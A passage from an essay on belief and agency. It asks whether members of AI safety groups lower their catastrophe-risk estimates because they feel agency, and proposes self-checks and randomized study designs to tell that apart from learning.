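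In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) defends a narrower claim than James does. In his example, a smoker decides to quit, although she knows that most people who quit for good have tried several times, often as many as 8 to 10. Her doctor, who knows everything she knows, should think she will probably smoke again. But if she thinks so too, Marušić argues, her decision isn't serious. She can't sincerely tell her family that she won't smoke anymore, and it makes little sense for her to move her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section.

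His solution is that she should believe she will succeed, against the evidence, if quitting makes practical sense. An outsider can only predict what she will do, but she decides it, so her reasons for quitting determine what she should believe about it. He develops this view at greater length in *Evidence and Agency*, a book about promises and resolutions.

This applies only to what is "up to us", which Marušić defines strictly as something a person could fail at only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to a smoker in this sense, because she will succeed as long as she keeps trying. An applicant to Yale Law School could do her best and still lose to stronger applicants, so getting in is not up to her. He therefore rejects the use that most interested James, believing in God for practical reasons, because nobody can make God exist by trying.

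Preventing an AI catastrophe fails Marušić's test, because Ruth could write letters for the rest of her life and it could still happen. On his view, she may believe that she will keep going to meetings, even if most new members drift away, but not that the meetings will succeed.

Ruth might reply that preventing catastrophe is up to humanity, even if it isn't up to her. Marušić discusses a similar problem with marriage. A bride can promise to stay with her husband for life even though he might leave her, because everyone at the wedding understands that they should set this possibility aside. A campaigner could likewise set aside the possibility that governments and companies refuse to cooperate. But an estimate of the risk of catastrophe should include that possibility, so she would be answering a different question.

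The dispute matters more for someone powerful. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that the head of the AI company will keep her project canceled once investors complain. They should lower their risk estimates by 2.4 points rather than 4. If Marušić is right, she may treat her own resolve as settled and lower her estimate by the full 4. The two reductions then differ by 1.6 points, compared with a fraction of 0.002 points in Ruth's case.

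### Objections to believing against the evidence

In *Hope*, Rioux argues that a serious decision doesn't require belief. Her example is Betsy, who has decided to run a marathon despite a bad record of keeping up with exercise. Betsy registers for the race, tries different training plans and hires an expensive coach. She says she isn't confident of succeeding but doesn't believe she will fail either. She might even put money aside for next year's race in case she misses this one, but it would be strange to call her insincere.

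Betsy's doubts are also useful to her. She pays for a coach because she knows she may not get out of bed without one. Someone who already believed she would run the race could decide to save the coach's fee. Rioux thinks Marušić's view would too often excuse people from such precautions, although Marušić does allow them to take their weaknesses into account when choosing a method.

His view faces a further difficulty. If Betsy hires the coach, her old record is a weaker guide to her chances, because she is now doing something different. By the time she can reasonably believe that she will run, she may have ordinary evidence that she will. It is then hard to find a case in which a sensible person has to believe against the evidence.

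One might avoid the problem by resolving only to try. In *Promising to Try* (2015), Marušić argues that this leads to a dilemma. If trying means holding out against every temptation, the promise goes against the evidence just as much as before, and if it doesn't, the person hasn't committed to enough. The dilemma may be real for smokers, but it is much less of a problem for Ruth. A resolution to try is a full commitment for her, because she can try as hard as anyone could and still not prevent a catastrophe.

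Rioux proposes that Betsy needs hope. On Rioux's account, a person who hopes wants an outcome, thinks it possible but not certain, and keeps her attention on the possibility of success instead of letting past failures distract her from it. This helps her notice ways to succeed. Betsy can hope in this way without overestimating her chances, and Ruth could do the same while leaving her estimate at 30%.

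In practice, it might be difficult to keep hope from affecting an estimate of probability. Tom spends his days imagining how his method could succeed, as Rioux recommends, and people may judge an outcome more likely when they can easily picture it. So even if his hope is reasonable, it could raise his *p* from 20% towards 50%. He would do well to write down his estimate before a day of planning.

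### Checks a person can make

Ruth can ask herself what the risk would be if she had never joined, keeping everything she has learned about AI and about other people's work and removing only her own contribution. Her answer should be practically the same as her current estimate. If that estimate is 20% and she answers 27%, she is crediting herself with lowering the risk by 7 points, which is 3,500 times an equal share.

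This test will detect whether someone overrates her own influence, but not whether she overrates her group's. It also won't detect the effect of a change in mood. Ruth can imagine that she stayed at home in March, but she is still imagining it in her calmer November mood. And anyone who knows the purpose of the question can pass by repeating the same number.

She can also estimate parts of the danger that her work can't affect. If her group campaigns only for a law in her own state, she might estimate the chance that a foreign military causes a catastrophe with its own AI. If this estimate also fell by a third over the summer, with no relevant news, her belief in the campaign can't sensibly explain the drop, and a general change of mood becomes more likely. The students in Taylor and Gollwitzer's experiment likewise felt safer from uncontrollable dangers after planning a project.

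If Ruth's estimate has fallen only for the part of the risk her group works on, the result is harder to interpret, because real progress and a feeling of agency would both produce it. The check also requires an estimate of each part from before she joined, so people who want to use it later should write down several estimates early, with the date and the exact question. Memory is a poor substitute, since Ruth may now remember March as more frightening than it was.

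The most useful check is probably to name the evidence and ask whether it would persuade an outsider. Ruth could list what she has learned since March, cross out the repetitions, and write beside each item how much more likely it is if no catastrophe comes than if one does. The ratios should multiply to about 1.7. One encouraging paper and a pleasant summer would not be enough to reach that figure.

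Ruth should then show her list to somebody else. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people see bias more readily in others than in themselves, so Ruth's verdict on her list isn't very reliable. A colleague at the hospital would do if he understands the evidence and doesn't mind disappointing her. They should compare proportional changes in their odds, not changes in percentage points. If he starts at 10%, evidence that justifies lowering Ruth's estimate from 30% to 20% should lower his to about 6%.

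An outsider can also be too skeptical, dismissing a technical result because he can't follow it or a legislator's private assurance because he wasn't there to hear it. If Ruth's evidence doesn't change his mind, it is either weak or hard to share, and she needs to find out which.

### Studies that could separate the causes

Researchers could start by collecting dated estimates from people before they apply to join anything. The questions would have to keep the same wording, and several estimates would be much better than one. If a person says 20% in October and January, 30% in March when she joins, and 20% in November, regression to the mean is the obvious explanation for the drop. It would no longer be the obvious explanation if she had said 30% every time until she joined.

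Such a study would have to be large. If one person in 200 joined an AI safety group within a year, researchers would have to follow 10,000 people to get 50 joiners. They could save money by recruiting people who subscribe to a newsletter or attend a first talk, but some of those people would already be at their most alarmed. Researchers could use the people who never joined to measure how much the news had changed everybody's estimates, but not to learn what the joiners would have thought if they had not joined, because joiners may be more interested in the subject and read more about it anyway.

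Keys found that workshop participants felt more capable and emotionally steadier about a year later, but his study could not establish whether they reasoned better. Of 196 people who completed a survey shortly before a workshop, 135 completed the later one. Their self-efficacy, the belief that they could solve problems and meet challenges, had risen by 0.16 standard deviations, and their emotional stability by 0.13. Keys found no change in the four cognitive biases he tested, but participants had shown no significant bias on three of them to begin with, so he could hardly have detected an improvement in those three. If an AI safety group showed the same result and its members' risk estimates fell, we could not tell whether the fall came from better reasoning or from a stronger feeling of agency.

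Another problem is that 61 people didn't answer the second survey. If none of them had changed, the true average effects would be 69% as large as the reported ones. For two workshops, Keys followed up with the missing people until 88% had replied, and the average improvement on a combined score was the same as in the full sample. Missing answers might distort the results more in an AI safety group, because a change in members' estimates can itself make them leave.

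Random admission would solve more of these problems. A fellowship or course with too many good applicants could draw lots to decide who starts this year and who waits until next year. The two groups would have been similarly alarmed when they applied, and they would hear the same news during the year. If the admitted group's average estimate fell by 8 points and the waiting group's by 5, the program would have caused about 3 points of the fall. Researchers who studied only the admitted group would have attributed all 8 points to the program.

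CFAR ran a small randomized trial in 2012 but decided against one for its later study, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year. *On an RCT for ESPR*, an essay about evaluating a European summer program on rationality, describes the later study as about as rigorous as research without a control group can be, but recommends a randomized trial before any ambitious expansion. It cites teaching slides in which other methods gave an effect four or five times as large as a randomized trial did, or one about the same size as the trial's but in the opposite direction.

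The essay also warns that a trial in a program with 20 to 30 students a year would take years to produce a clear answer. If a program lowered catastrophe estimates by 5 points, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A program that admitted 25 people a year and kept 25 waiting would take nearly six years to reach that number, so several programs would have to pool their results.

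Random admission also has limits. People on the waiting list may join a local group, which would hide some of the effect, or become discouraged, which would distort the comparison. The result would cover applicants to competitive programs and might not hold for Ruth, who only walked into a meeting. Most importantly, it would show that a program changed people's estimates but not how, because fellows learn about AI and gain colleagues at the same time.

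Researchers would therefore need to measure efficacy, knowledge and distress separately, before and after the program. The table gives the most natural interpretation of some possible results.

| Admitted group, compared with the waiting group | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Lower estimates, more knowledge, similar efficacy | They learned something reassuring |
| Lower estimates, greater efficacy, similar knowledge | Felt agency lowered their estimates, or they copied their colleagues' figures |
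| Lower estimates, less distress, similar efficacy and knowledge | They became less afraid, and their estimates followed |
| Similar estimates, greater efficacy | Felt agency has little effect, or alarming lessons canceled it out |
| Higher estimates | The lessons were alarming, the work was discouraging, or the group expected high figures |

None of these readings is certain. Someone who lowers her estimate of a risk for good reasons may then feel more capable, so finding both changes doesn't show which came first. Measuring the feeling and the estimate every month would help. A knowledge test has a different weakness, because it can show that people learned true facts but not that those facts were a fair selection of the evidence.

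The researchers could also ask for two estimates, one of the actual risk and one that assumes no outside intervention in AI companies, as the question put to the Harvard audience did. Among people campaigning for a law, confidence in the campaign should lower only the first estimate. If both estimates fell, that would suggest the campaigners had learned something about the technology or had become less afraid.

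A program could separate learning from agency more directly by randomly assigning some applicants to do only the reading, at home, and others to do the same reading and also join a campaign. Suppose the readers' risk estimates fell by 4 points and the campaigners' by 10. The reading would account for 4 of those 10 points. Felt agency would be a leading explanation for the other 6, but campaigners also meet legislators and researchers, who may tell them things that aren't in the reading.
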